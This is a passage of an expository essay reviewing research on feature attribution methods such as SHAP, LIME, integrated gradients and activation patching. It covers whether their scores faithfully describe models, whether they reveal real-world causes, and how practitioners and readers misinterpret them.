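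The theorem doesn't apply to gradients because they don't depend on a baseline. For a small enough change, the gradient always gives the right answer. In the experiments, gradients and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets. This fits the earlier finding that people predicted a model's response better from LIME explanations than from SHAP scores. On images, every method was close to guessing.

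Direct queries also avoid it. A question about one change to one form takes a single run of the model, but broader questions take more. Suppose we want to know whether the output responds to a feature anywhere in a range 0.05 wide, and the output can't change faster than the feature does. If the output moves by at least 0.01 somewhere, it must differ from its starting value in at least a fifth of the range, so eleven random queries have a 91% chance of detecting the change. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that testing ten pixels of a watermark at once takes roughly 20,000.

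*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different theorem, that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Retraining can produce an equally good model that relies on the other feature in a correlated pair. A ranking that orders the two features must then either change or misdescribe one of the models. The theorem counts against using a single ranking for a dataset, but not against a ranking for one particular model.

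### Removing words

Researchers often test explanations by removing the features with the highest scores and measuring how much the output changes. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, described such tests as the common way to measure the fidelity of local post-hoc explanations, none of which they considered fully faithful. Sarpong and Commey warn that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. One way is to check whether the scores sum to the change in output. Complete methods pass that test by definition, even on the models that Bilodeau and colleagues constructed to make such methods fail.

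*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) examined two removal tests on six text datasets. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's confidence when the analyst keeps only the words the explanation selected, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the analyst removes only those words, so a large drop is good. If a model is 90% confident that a review is positive, 85% confident with only the selected words and 30% confident without them, sufficiency is 5 points and comprehensiveness is 60.

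An analyst who removes words from an input usually has to put something in their place, such as a mask symbol. Hase and colleagues imagine a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Removing the only word leaves just the mask, so the importance of "superb" is the output for "superb" minus the output for the mask. No training example contained the mask, so the output for it depends largely on the model's starting weights and the training settings. Two copies of the model might both give "superb" a 95% probability of being positive, while one gives the mask 50% and the other gives it 90%. The importance of "superb" would then be 45 points in one copy and 5 in the other, though both learned the same thing about the word.

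Hase and colleagues object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, while such scores partly reflect accidents of training. They don't claim that the scores are false, since replacing the words did change the output.

Their remedy is to add, for every training text, a copy with the same label and between 50% and 95% of the words removed at random. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points and raised accuracy on texts with gaps by up to 22.9 points. The removal scores also changed a lot. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the best comprehensiveness score found by random search fell from 56 points to 32, which suggests that the original model's unfamiliarity with gaps had inflated its score. This is only indirect evidence about random starting weights, because it compares two kinds of training rather than two sets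 of starting weights.

Hase and colleagues also compared ways of finding the most important words, allowing about 1,000 runs of the model per explanation. Only their own method, Parallel Local Search, consistently beat random search. It starts from ten random sets of words, makes small changes to each, and keeps any change that improves the test score. LIME did worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. The comparison favors random search, though, because it tries many sets and keeps the one that scores best on the test, whereas LIME doesn't use the test score.

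Removal tests are still common. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports one on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. The researchers replaced sentences of the prompt with tokens that normally mark the end of a text, starting with the highest-scoring sentences. A prompt full of such tokens is probably unlike anything in the training data, so the objection from 2021 still applies.

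Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, added a comparison with chance. They took the top 20% of words by attribution score and recorded how often these preserved more of the prediction than random sets of the same size. They tested seven language models on four English datasets and, in separate tests, deleted the remaining words or replaced them with words from other texts. The choice between deletion and replacement sometimes changed the result. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, they ranked words by the attention that a Llama 3.2 model gave them. The top words beat random sets 86% of the time with deletion and 43% of the time with replacement. For a Qwen 2.5 model, both figures were about 77%.

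In 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method, deleting random sets of words had more effect than deleting the top words in more than half of comparisons. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, which often favoured words like "a" at the start of a sentence. Basu and Chakraborty call such explanations "anti-faithful", which seems too strong for some of them, as the share was within three points of 50% in six of the 18. They also reject extra training as a remedy in an audit, because it tests explanations of the retrained model and not of the one in use, which the auditor wants to know about.

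Developers can avoid that difficulty by including masked words in the original training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a language model trained to fill in masked words, so a masked word is an ordinary input for it. They count an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effect of an intervention to within a set tolerance. The model's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Training with masked words removes one source of error, but an attribution method could still divide the credit badly between words.

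### Changing the parts of a network

Removing words from a model's input can show which words it uses, but not how it uses them. To find that out, researchers intervene on the network's internal parts. According to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), people who call an interpretability method "causal" typically mean that it intervenes in this way.

In an ablation, the researcher replaces the output of one part of a model with zero, its average, or its value for another input. If the model then stops captioning pictures of dogs correctly, that part probably helped it caption them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare ablations to studies of brain damage and point out that an ablation can show whether a model uses a concept but not how.

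Activation patching is a more specific intervention. In the standard version, researchers run the model on two prompts and copy a part's output from one run into the other. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) uses the term more broadly, for a family of interventions. In a well-known example, the small language model GPT-2 is given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Researchers patch one attention head, a component that moves information between words, and measure how much the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" changes.

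Changing one part at a time can miss a cause that has a backup, like the savings of the loan applicant who also had a guarantor. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, propose a test for this. Let Y(u, v) be the output when the researcher sets part A to u and part B to v, with 0 meaning that the part keeps its original value. The test calculates

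$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0).$$

T is zero if changing B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. If 1 stands for approval and the two changes remove the applicant's savings and her guarantor, T is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so the two facts interact.

Kadu and colleagues also show in theory how much patching one part at a time can miss. A cubic function of two parts has ten coefficients. If one part feeds the other through a straight-line relationship, patching them separately gives only seven independent facts about the coefficients. With five parts, patching each one separately gives 16 independent facts about 56 coefficients.

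In GPT-2 the interaction was small, at least in one case. Kadu and colleagues tested pairs of heads that earlier researchers had identified in the "Mary" task. In a typical run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by 2.62% of its usual size, although the largest deviation was 17.4%. When they repeated the experiment with 24 new prompts, the interaction stayed within the size limits they had set in advance. They held the later head's output fixed, so they didn't test whether the earlier head changes what the later one produces.

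### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues give a standard for when a simpler, higher-level account of a network is correct. A researcher writes an algorithm and matches each of its variables to a part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

In their example, a network is given two pairs of shapes and must answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. For triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". Suppose the researcher replaces the result for the first pair with the result from another input, which starts with a square and a triangle. Neither pair then counts as matching, so the algorithm's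 answer becomes "true". If a group of neurons in the network holds the result for the first pair, copying those neurons' values from the other input should make the network answer "true" as well.

Geiger and colleagues hand-built a network that passes every such test. For a trained network, the share of tests in which the algorithm correctly predicts the output can measure how faithful the algorithm is to the network.

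LIME isn't designed to meet this standard, because it uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways get the same explanation, so LIME can't support a claim about how a network works internally.

Integrated gradients are more closely connected to patching. With a suitable baseline, the scores for all the neurons in a layer sum to exactly the effect of patching the whole layer. This follows from completeness, which guarantees only the total, so the individual scores can still have the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues describe.

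### SHAP scores inside GPT-2

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for more meaningful units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, then reconstructs the activity from them. Many of these features respond to one recognisable concept. Researchers can remove or strengthen a feature, pass the altered activity back to the model and see how its output changes.

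In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether attribution scores predict the effects of changing a model. They used the small version of GPT-2, a dictionary of 32,768 features, and sentences from film reviews. They trained separate classifiers, called probes, to predict from the features whether a sentence was positive, and calculated attribution scores for the probes. Then they strengthened each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

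When the probe was a small neural network, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed with one another, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28. Their correlations with the direction of the effects ranged from −0.16 to −0.03, and none of these was statistically significant. Agreement among the methods is therefore little evidence that any of them matches the effects.

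Xie and Al-Moubayed compared each intervention with a run in which the autoencoder reconstructed the activity unaltered, so that they would not mistake reconstruction errors for effects. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, SHAP and integrated gradients still correlated significantly with effect size for the neural-network probe, but no correlation remained significant when they pooled ten random selections of 20 features.

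SHAP scores for a single sentence predicted the effects of removing features in that sentence far better than scores averaged over 2,000 sentences did. But removing an inactive feature does nothing, and single-sentence scores largely reflect which features are active. Another control therefore compared the scores on active features only. There, the single-sentence scores still predicted the direction of an effect better, but not its size.

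Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a short clause with a positive or negative word, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't 79% of the time. When they deleted such a word, SHAP did so only 52% of the time, about the same as chance.

The study is weaker evidence against SHAP than it appears from these figures, because the researchers computed the scores for a probe but measured the effects in GPT-2. SHAP scores are exact for a linear probe, as they were for the LendingClub model, so any mismatch with GPT-2 must come from a difference between the probe and GPT-2, or from how the researchers combined the scores.

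How the scores are combined matters a great deal. For the linear probe, a feature's averaged SHAP score equals its weight times the gap between its average in the test sentences and its average in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same reviews, so the size and sign of the gap are mostly due to chance. Unsurprisingly, the averaged scores had a correlation of −0.05 with the direction of the effects, compared with 0.41 for the probe's weights alone. All three methods used the same background sentences, so the same chance differences may also have increased their agreement.

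### Uses that the evidence supports

Anyone who can run the model can reasonably use attribution scores to decide what to test. A lender whose model uses 200 fields can't try every combination of changes, but it can change each of the ten highest-scoring fields. If it then tells the applicant only about effects it has observed, a misleading score wastes a few runs.

Without such a check, it is safest to interpret attributions narrowly. In a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, a SHAP score under the marginal rule gives the average effect of replacing a person's value with other people's values. A gradient gives the effect of a very small change. For text, a claim that certain words mattered is more credible if keeping only those words preserves the prediction better than keeping random words, under more than one way of removing the rest. A claim about a network's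 internal parts needs an intervention on those parts, and on several together if one might compensate for another.

Little evidence supports using a low attribution score to conclude that a model ignores a feature. To find out whether a model uses the sex field, an auditor should switch that field for many applicants and count how many decisions change.

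## Whether attributions can reveal causes in the world

Switching the sex field shows how a model uses that field, but it doesn't show what would happen if a real quantity changed. Correctly calculated importance scores can mislead someone who wants to know the effect of a real change, even when the model predicts as well as possible.

Suppose an outcome Y equals 2T + 3Z, where Z is a confounder that also affects T. T and Z each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. Raising T by 1 raises Y by 2. But if nobody has recorded Z, the best linear model has a slope of 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5, because Z tends to be high when T is high. With Z in the model, the slope for T is 2.

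More data won't move the estimated slope from 3.5 towards the true slope of 2. In a model that uses only T, a slope of 2 gives a mean squared error of 9, while a slope of 3.5 gives 6.75, so training favours the wrong slope. This is one way to see why Lipton warned that learned associations need not be causes. The data also don't show that 3.5 is wrong, because the variances and covariances could all be the same if T affected Z instead of the other way round. In that case, raising T by 1 would raise Y by 3.5.

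Adding a feature can also hide an effect, as antibody levels did in the flu example. Suppose T affects Y only through M, where M is T plus noise and Y is 2M. Raising T by 1 again raises Y by 2, but T has a slope of 0 in a model that includes M, because T doesn't help predict Y once M is known.

SHAP scores have the same problem. Under the marginal rule, a person whose T is one unit above average gets a score for T of 3.5, 2 or 0 in these three models, and each score describes its model correctly.

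### When a plot of the model shows a real effect

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. The analyst sets that feature to the same value for everyone in the data, leaves the other columns alone, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. If g is the model, S the chosen feature and C all the others, the plot shows

$$g_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[g(x_S, X_C)\bigr].$$

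This is the marginal rule with only one feature known. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that it has the same form as Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment formula, which calculates the effect of an intervention from observational data:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}_{X_C}\bigl[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x_S,\, X_C]\bigr].$$

The two are equal if the model correctly predicts the average outcome for every combination of features. In the invented flu population, such a model uses both vaccination and frailty. Its average prediction is 6% if the analyst marks everyone as vaccinated and 12% if she marks everyone as unvaccinated, the same rates a vaccine lottery would produce.

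The adjustment formula itself is valid only if the other features meet the back-door criterion, which has two parts:

- None of them is a direct or indirect effect of the chosen feature.
- Together they block every back-door path, meaning every path between the chosen feature and the outcome that begins with an arrow into the chosen feature. These paths usually run through a common cause.

Including M breaks the first condition, and leaving out Z breaks the second. Recording a common cause isn't always enough either. Zhao and Hastie draw a graph in which one variable blocks a back-door path but is a collider on another, so adjusting for it alone opens the second path.

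They conclude that a causal reading requires a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of the subject to defend the back-door criterion, and a suitable plot. The knowledge is usually the hardest requirement to meet. The criterion is especially hard to defend for a chart that ranks all of a model's features, because it can hold for every feature at once only if no feature affects another.

Zhao and Hastie's main example uses house prices in 506 areas of Boston. They trained three kinds of model and plotted predicted price against nitrogen oxide pollution. Predicted prices hardly changed until pollution reached about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, and then they fell. To interpret this drop as an effect of pollution, they assume that pollution doesn't affect any of the other features. That is debatable, since one of those features is the percentage of lower-class residents, and richer people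 may move away from dirty air. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or due to remaining confounding.

Another feature, distance from the city's employment centres, appears to have two opposite effects. In the raw data, houses further out cost more. But when Zhao and Hastie varied the distance in a random forest and held the other features fixed, the predicted price fell with distance, with most of the drop very close to the centres. They interpret the raw pattern as the total effect of distance, which includes the effect of lower crime in the suburbs, and the model's response as the direct effect. If they are right, people will pay more to live near work, but not enough to offset drawbacks such as higher crime.

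*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves a more general version of this point for the model's output. A partial dependence plot shows a natural direct effect, the effect of changing one feature while the others keep their original values. To show the total effect, the analyst needs a causal model that specifies how the other features would respond.

### Effects in equally accurate models

More than one model can predict the same data well. When Zhao and Hastie studied the fuel economy of 398 cars, their three algorithms gave different results on whether fuel economy rose or fell with acceleration time.

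Fisher and colleagues respond to this problem by reporting a range of importance values. For a single model, they use permutation importance, which they call model reliance. They then find the lowest and highest model reliance among all models of a given type whose expected loss is within some margin ε of a reference model's, and call this range model class reliance.

Suppose X2 is a copy of X1, and Y equals X1 plus noise, where X1 and the noise each have variance 1. The model aX1 + (1 − a)X2 predicts equally well for every a, and its reliance on X1 is 1 + 2a². As a goes from 0 to 1, this reliance rises from 1, which means no reliance, to 3. An analyst who saw only one of these models could easily believe that X1 was essential or useless, depending on which one it was.

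Fisher and colleagues hope that some of the accurate models will rely on a feature as much as the real process does. This can fail if a confounder is missing. In the example with T and Z, an analyst who has no data on Z and accepts models with up to 10% more error than the best one will find slopes for T between 2.7 and 4.3, which excludes the true slope of 2. The range shows how much the slope depends on the choice of model, but a missing confounder can shift the slopes in all the models in the same direction.

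They used the method on COMPAS, the secret tool for scoring defendants, and concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in its scores. This conclusion is about COMPAS, not the causes of crime, and it assumes that at least one of their accurate models relied on these features as much as COMPAS does.

They also prove a link between reliance and real effects. Let T be a treatment that people either get or don't get, and C the other features. Suppose no hidden confounder affects both treatment and outcome, and people with every combination of other features have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. Let f₀ be the ideal model, which gives the true average outcome for each combination, and let τ(C) be the average effect of treatment on people with features C. With squared error as the loss, their formula simplifies to

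$$MR(f_0) = 1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid T, C)]} \sum_{t \in \{0,1\}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(C)^2 \mid T = t\bigr].$$

Larger effects give higher reliance, but reliance also depends on how unpredictable the outcome is and how many people get the treatment. In the flu population, the vaccine halves everyone's risk, but the ideal model's reliance on vaccination is only 1.04. Shuffling the vaccination records raises the loss by 4%, because even the ideal model can't predict very well who will catch flu. If everyone got a treatment, reliance would be 1 however well the treatment worked. And since the formula squares the effects, reliance doesn't show whether a treatment helps or harms. So even with an ideal model and no confounding, ranking features by reliance can give a different order from ranking them by the size of their effects.

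### A business with known causes

SHAP's documentation includes a warning about causal readings, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. In it, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including Scott Lundberg, who introduced SHAP, simulated 10,000 customers who could renew a subscription. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict renewal from eight features. They withheld two variables from the model: how much each customer needed the product and how many bugs the customer ran into. Because they had written the simulation, they could observe any feature's true effect by setting it to a chosen value and running the simulation again.

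| Feature | True effect on renewal | Effect suggested by SHAP | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | none | positive | Customers who need the product report more bugs |
| Discount | slightly positive | negative | Customers who need the product less get bigger discounts |
| Ad spending | none | positive | Spending follows usage and recent upgrades |
| Sales calls | positive | positive, but too small | Calls work partly through other interactions, which are also in the model |
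| State of the economy | positive | about right | It is independent of the other features and the hidden variables |

Nobody would add bugs to keep customers, so that mistake is easy to catch. Dillon and colleagues worry more about ad spending, because a company would readily believe that advertising works and might learn otherwise only after spending more on it. The error about discounts would also be costly, because a manager who trusted the SHAP plot would cut them. By the simulation's equations, raising a discount from zero to 50% would raise a customer's chance of renewing from 50% to about 54%.

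To repair some of these estimates, Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning, which estimates the average effect of one feature in three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the feature from its possible confounders, and subtract the predictions from the actual values.
2. Do the same for the outcome, using the same confounders.
3. Fit what is left of the outcome to what is left of the feature. The slope is the estimated effect.

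In the example with T and Z, the predictions from Z are 0.5Z for T and 4Z for Y. Subtracting them leaves T − 0.5Z for T and 2T + 3Z − 4Z, or 2T − Z, for Y. The second is twice the first, so the estimate is 2, the correct value.

Double machine learning correctly found no evidence that ad spending had an effect (p = 0.85). It first removes whatever usage and upgrades can predict, then tests for an effect of ad spending. XGBoost had the same columns but got the effect of ad spending wrong, because its training favours simple models and ad spending summarises usage and upgrades in one column.

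It failed for discounts. The estimated effect was large and negative even after controlling for the seven other features, because none of them fully recorded how much a customer needed the product. Dillon and colleagues say that the number of bugs reported has the same problem. Without a record of the hidden variable, or of something closely related to it, the company would need some source of randomness, such as a lottery for discounts or a case where chance or an arbitrary cut-off had decided who got one.

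Sales calls lead to other interactions with the customer, so controlling for those interactions removes part of the calls' effect, just as including M did. Dillon and colleagues trained a new model on sales calls alone, and its SHAP scores came closer to the true effect. Leaving out the other features introduced no confounding because the simulation assigned calls at random. In a real company, salespeople would probably choose whom to call, and a model trained on calls alone would be confounded.

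Dillon and colleagues advise analysts to control for a feature when they are unsure about it, because omitting a necessary control tends to produce a false effect, whereas adding an unnecessary one tends to hide a real effect. Colliders are an exception. In the diabetes example from *cc-Shapley*, controlling for the glucose reading, a collider, made a high BMI look protective.

### Tests against known effects

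The subscription example shows how the mistakes arise, but it was designed to contain them. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, ran a broader test on 100 simulated datasets. Conditions were close to ideal, since each dataset had between 3 and 100 independent features, no confounding, and an outcome determined by a noiseless linear rule. The models they trained were 82% to 99% accurate.

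Ragodos and colleagues still found poor results when they checked how often a feature's score had the same sign as its true effect. In datasets with more than 20 features, SHAP was generally right less than half the time, and LIME about half the time. Both also did badly at ranking the features and finding the three most important ones.

SHAP's result mostly reflects how Ragodos and colleagues read the scores. As in the tests by Bilodeau and colleagues, a feature with a positive effect gets a negative score for everyone whose value is below average. If features are symmetrically distributed, the signs of the scores will therefore match those of the true effects about half the time, even if the model is perfect. Ragodos and colleagues explain this themselves and suggest dividing each score by the difference between the feature's value and its average. In a simulation of loan approvals with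 ten features, this raised the average rank correlation with the true effects from about 0 to about 0.6. LIME's result is more worrying, because its coefficients are supposed to be slopes. Taking more samples around each input and widening the neighbourhood helped.

In the loan simulation, one feature also affected another. Being married slightly raised an applicant's chance of approval and made having a cosigner more likely, which raised the chance further. SHAP and LIME almost never gave marriage the right sign, even after the SHAP scores were corrected. Both did better when Ragodos and colleagues made having a cosigner independent of marriage.

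Finally, they tried their recommended corrections on real home loan records. The results agreed more closely with the coefficients of a published regression, which they treated as the truth. But that regression analyzed the same records and could have left out the same confounders.

Two tests from 2026 suggest that extra causal information helps a great deal. On the artificial data where Michiels and colleagues knew how a model's output would respond to interventions, ordinary integrated gradients and the conditional rule did much worse than methods that use a causal graph. In the second test, they simulated developing cells in which known regulatory genes drove the changes, and trained a neural network to predict how far each cell had developed. Causal integrated gradients ranked those regulators highest, and the best method without a graph was a version of SHAP that groups features. This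 test comes closer to testing claims about the world, since the regulators drive the simulated cells and not just the neural network's output. But causal integrated gradients was given the true regulatory network, which biologists usually don't have.

Flaxman and colleagues estimate causal effects directly from data instead of explaining a prediction model. Their neural network, FADO, takes a table of data and estimates how much the outcome would change if someone raised each feature from one standard deviation below its average to one above. They trained it on artificial tables from known causal systems, so they could calculate the right answers.

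They compared FADO with SHAP on five small causal graphs. SHAP gave high scores to an effect of the outcome and to a collider, although changing either would not affect the outcome. It gave a low score to a cause that affected the outcome only through another feature. FADO's scores for all three were about right. On new systems from 11 families, the correlation between FADO's estimates and the true effects ranged from 0.74 to 0.99, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for estimates based on each feature's simple correlation with the outcome.

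These are impressive numbers, but the test systems came from the same families as the training data, and the lowest correlation was for a family with hidden confounders. Flaxman and colleagues also prove that when several causal systems fit the data equally well, the ideal version of FADO averages their effects, weighted by how common each system was in training. Suppose X and Y are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6. The effect of X on Y is 1.2 standard deviations if X causes Y, and zero if Y causes X. If both systems were equally common in training, the ideal estimate is 0.6, which is wrong either way. FADO still needs causal assumptions, but its developers make them when they choose the training data, so a user may not notice them.

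### Attributions as a source of hypotheses

Ragodos and colleagues reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data from the explanations. Sarpong and Commey likewise call causal readings a pervasive failure. They object, for example, to the claim that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". A more moderate position is that attributions can suggest causes for researchers to test. Ragodos and colleagues support this use, citing a study in which researchers used SHAP to find features that predicted restaurants' survival and then estimated the features' effects with a causal inference method. Zhao and Hastie support the same use of partial dependence plots.

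Using attributions to choose what to test can be worthwhile even if most of the suggestions are wrong. Suppose 40 of 1,000 genes affect the response to a drug, and a laboratory can test 50. If it picks genes at random, it will find two of the 40 on average. If it tests the 50 with the highest attribution scores, and one in five of those affects the response, it will find ten.

But the scores don't always do better than a simpler way of choosing which features to test. In the subscription example, the three features with the highest SHAP importance were discounts, ad spending and bugs reported. A company that tested them would find that two had no effect and the third had a small effect in the opposite direction from what SHAP suggested. Someone who knew the business might have tested sales calls first.

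A list of high scores can also leave out important causes. A cause that works entirely through another feature may score close to zero, so researchers would not think to test it. They can reduce this risk by training a second model without the features that might carry its effect, as Dillon and colleagues did for sales calls.

Some researchers use attributions earlier in a causal study. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) describes a study of patients with bleeding around the brain, in which SHAP identified the variables that predicted who received rescue therapy. The researchers then used those variables to match treated patients with similar untreated ones. This is reasonable as a check on a doctor's list of confounders but risky as a replacement for it, because a confounder must affect the outcome as well as the treatment. When Z has a coefficient of 3 and a covariance of 0.5 with T, leaving it out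 adds 1.5 to the slope. A variable with a coefficient of 30 and a covariance of 0.05 would add the same amount, but it would hardly help predict the treatment, so a list based on SHAP could easily omit it.

The follow-up study also has to be able to prove the hypothesis wrong. A company that saw the negative SHAP pattern for discounts might check it with double machine learning on the same records. It would get a large negative estimate and take the agreement as confirmation, although both methods were wrong for the same reason. Offering discounts to randomly chosen customers would be a real test, because who got the offer wouldn't depend on how much they needed the product.

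## How people read attributions

How often people interpret a correct score as a cause depends on who sees the scores, how they are worded, and what the reader already believes.

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people from roughly thirty organisations. Among those that already used explanations, feature importance was the most common technique, and Shapley values were the most common form of it. The main users were the engineers who built the models, and they used the scores to look for mistakes. One company found that its detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile.

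Organisations rarely showed the scores to the people affected by the decisions. They worried that the scores might reflect spurious correlations, so they wanted experts to look at them first. Slow computation and privacy concerns were also obstacles. Many said they would be keen to use causal explanations if any were available, and one chief scientist called finding causal factors "the holy grail of explainability".

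A firm that explained credit models for banks hoped to eventually show applicants its scores. Its explanations took the form "55% of the decision was decided by your age", followed by a remark that age was positively correlated with the predicted outcome. This is a misreading of the sign of a Shapley value, because a young applicant can get a positive score for age even if predicted risk falls with age.

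These interviews describe practice before 2020, and more recent evidence comes mostly from reviews of published papers. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* covers 169 studies, only 16 of which reported any explanation method. Seven of the 16 used SHAP, and researchers rarely checked whether the explanations were clinically useful.

### Explanations worded as causes

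Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) argue in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* that the form of these explanations encourages readers to interpret them causally. An importance chart implies that the outcome is Y *because* a feature is X. For example, a chart might list being over 56 among the reasons for a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. This explains the software's prediction, but a reader can easily conclude that age itself keeps people out of work.

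Wan and colleagues tested a related idea at a European public employment agency. Counsellors at six job centres saw a model's estimate of each newly registered person's risk of long-term unemployment, made their own assessment, and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. At three of the centres, they also saw the six features that SHAP ranked highest. From the counsellors' assessments, the researchers inferred which features the counsellors regarded as strong causes, such as receiving a social integration subsidy. They then compared cases where at least four of SHAP's six features were among these with cases where none were.

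| SHAP's features on the counsellors' list | Average confidence without SHAP | Average confidence with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.88 | 3.63 |
| Four or more | 3.73 | 3.77 |

Wan and colleagues found in their regression that seeing SHAP made counsellors less confident when its features did not match their beliefs, and hardly changed their confidence when the features matched. They emphasise the 0.28-point difference between these effects, which comes mostly from the drop in confidence without a match.

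The experiment suggests that people compare a chart with what they already believe, but it doesn't show that those beliefs are causal. Nobody asked the counsellors what causes unemployment. Wan and colleagues inferred the "strong causes" from associations between features and decisions, and a counsellor can treat a subsidy as a sign of trouble without thinking it prolongs unemployment. The agency also assigned whole job centres to the two groups, so some of the difference between the groups could be due to the centres.

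In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) report a field experiment in which employment counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation showed a feature about which they held a conflicting belief. The researchers think such a feature draws attention away from other relevant ones, and they call the result "causal overattribution".

### Misreadings in applied papers

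Sarpong and Commey say that published applied papers treat attributions as causal effects, although they don't name the papers. They list claims about the "underlying phenomenon", claims that a feature caused a positive prediction, and claims that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score. They say none of these claims follows without strong assumptions about how the data arose.

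That is too strict for the last two claims, which are about the model. Anyone with access to the model can test them by changing the input, regardless of what produced the data. The claim about one unit will usually fail the test if the score is a Shapley value.

Some papers go further and use attributions to plan real-world changes. *Improving clinical trial design using interpretable machine learning based prediction* describes a model trained on 8,880 phase 2 trials to predict which would end early. If the model predicts that a planned trial will end early, clinicians can use SHAP to find features of the protocol to reconsider, then run the model on the edited version. Suppose poorly funded research groups tend to use a certain exclusion criterion, and their trials end early for lack of money. Deleting the criterion would improve the forecast, so the edit would seem to have worked, but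 the trial would still run out of money.

*Unsupervised discovery of clinical disease signatures using probabilistic independence* is a less clear case. It uses SHAP values to calculate a "causal effect" on whether a nodule is malignant. The paper assumes a causal model in which hidden sources produce the patient's records, so the word "causal" is justified only to the extent that this assumption holds. The calculation also averages only the positive SHAP values. In a linear model, a symmetrically distributed feature that raises the risk would get the same average as one that lowers it equally, so readers can't tell from the average alone whether a source is harmful.

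Other papers warn against causal readings. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, about patients with brain haemorrhage, has a section called "SHAP and causal inference analysis", which says that SHAP does not infer causality. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, about fertility treatment, is more consistent. It warns that the high importance of embryo quality is not evidence that changing it would change the chance of a live birth. But the paper also recommends using the explanations to counsel patients, who may see the chart without reading the warning.

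Reading a score as a fact about the model can be very useful. In *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management*, some blood pressure drugs had high scores in a model that predicted hypertension. The researchers realised that some patients probably already had the condition but no diagnosis code, so they removed those patients and retrained the model. In the same paper, a fall-risk assessment was among the top predictors of heart attack, possibly because it indicated old age and frailty. Cancelling the assessments would not prevent heart attacks, but readers will not always know enough to recognise when a predictor is not a cause.

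### Experiments on readers

Most user studies test whether people understand the software. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 volunteers to predict whether an app would judge a drinker to be over the legal limit for driving. During training, some saw causal explanations, such as "John was over the limit because he drank 5 units". Others saw counterfactual explanations, for example, that he would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units. A control group saw only the outcome.

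In a later test without explanations, people who had seen counterfactual explanations predicted the app's answers better than the control group, but no better than people who had seen causal ones. They were still more satisfied with their explanations and trusted them more. The study can't show whether people wrongly infer causes, because the app used a standard formula for blood alcohol, and drinking more does raise blood alcohol.

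*Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021) compared SHAP with an interactive causal diagram, in which users can change a variable and watch the effects. The 18 participants had no expertise in machine learning. With the diagram, they changed variables that had no effect on the outcome 47% less often than with SHAP, and those changes were 36% smaller. The result is promising for a small study, but the diagram showed the structure of the model they were trying to understand. If one of its arrows had not matched the real world, people might have more readily picked up the mistake from the diagram.

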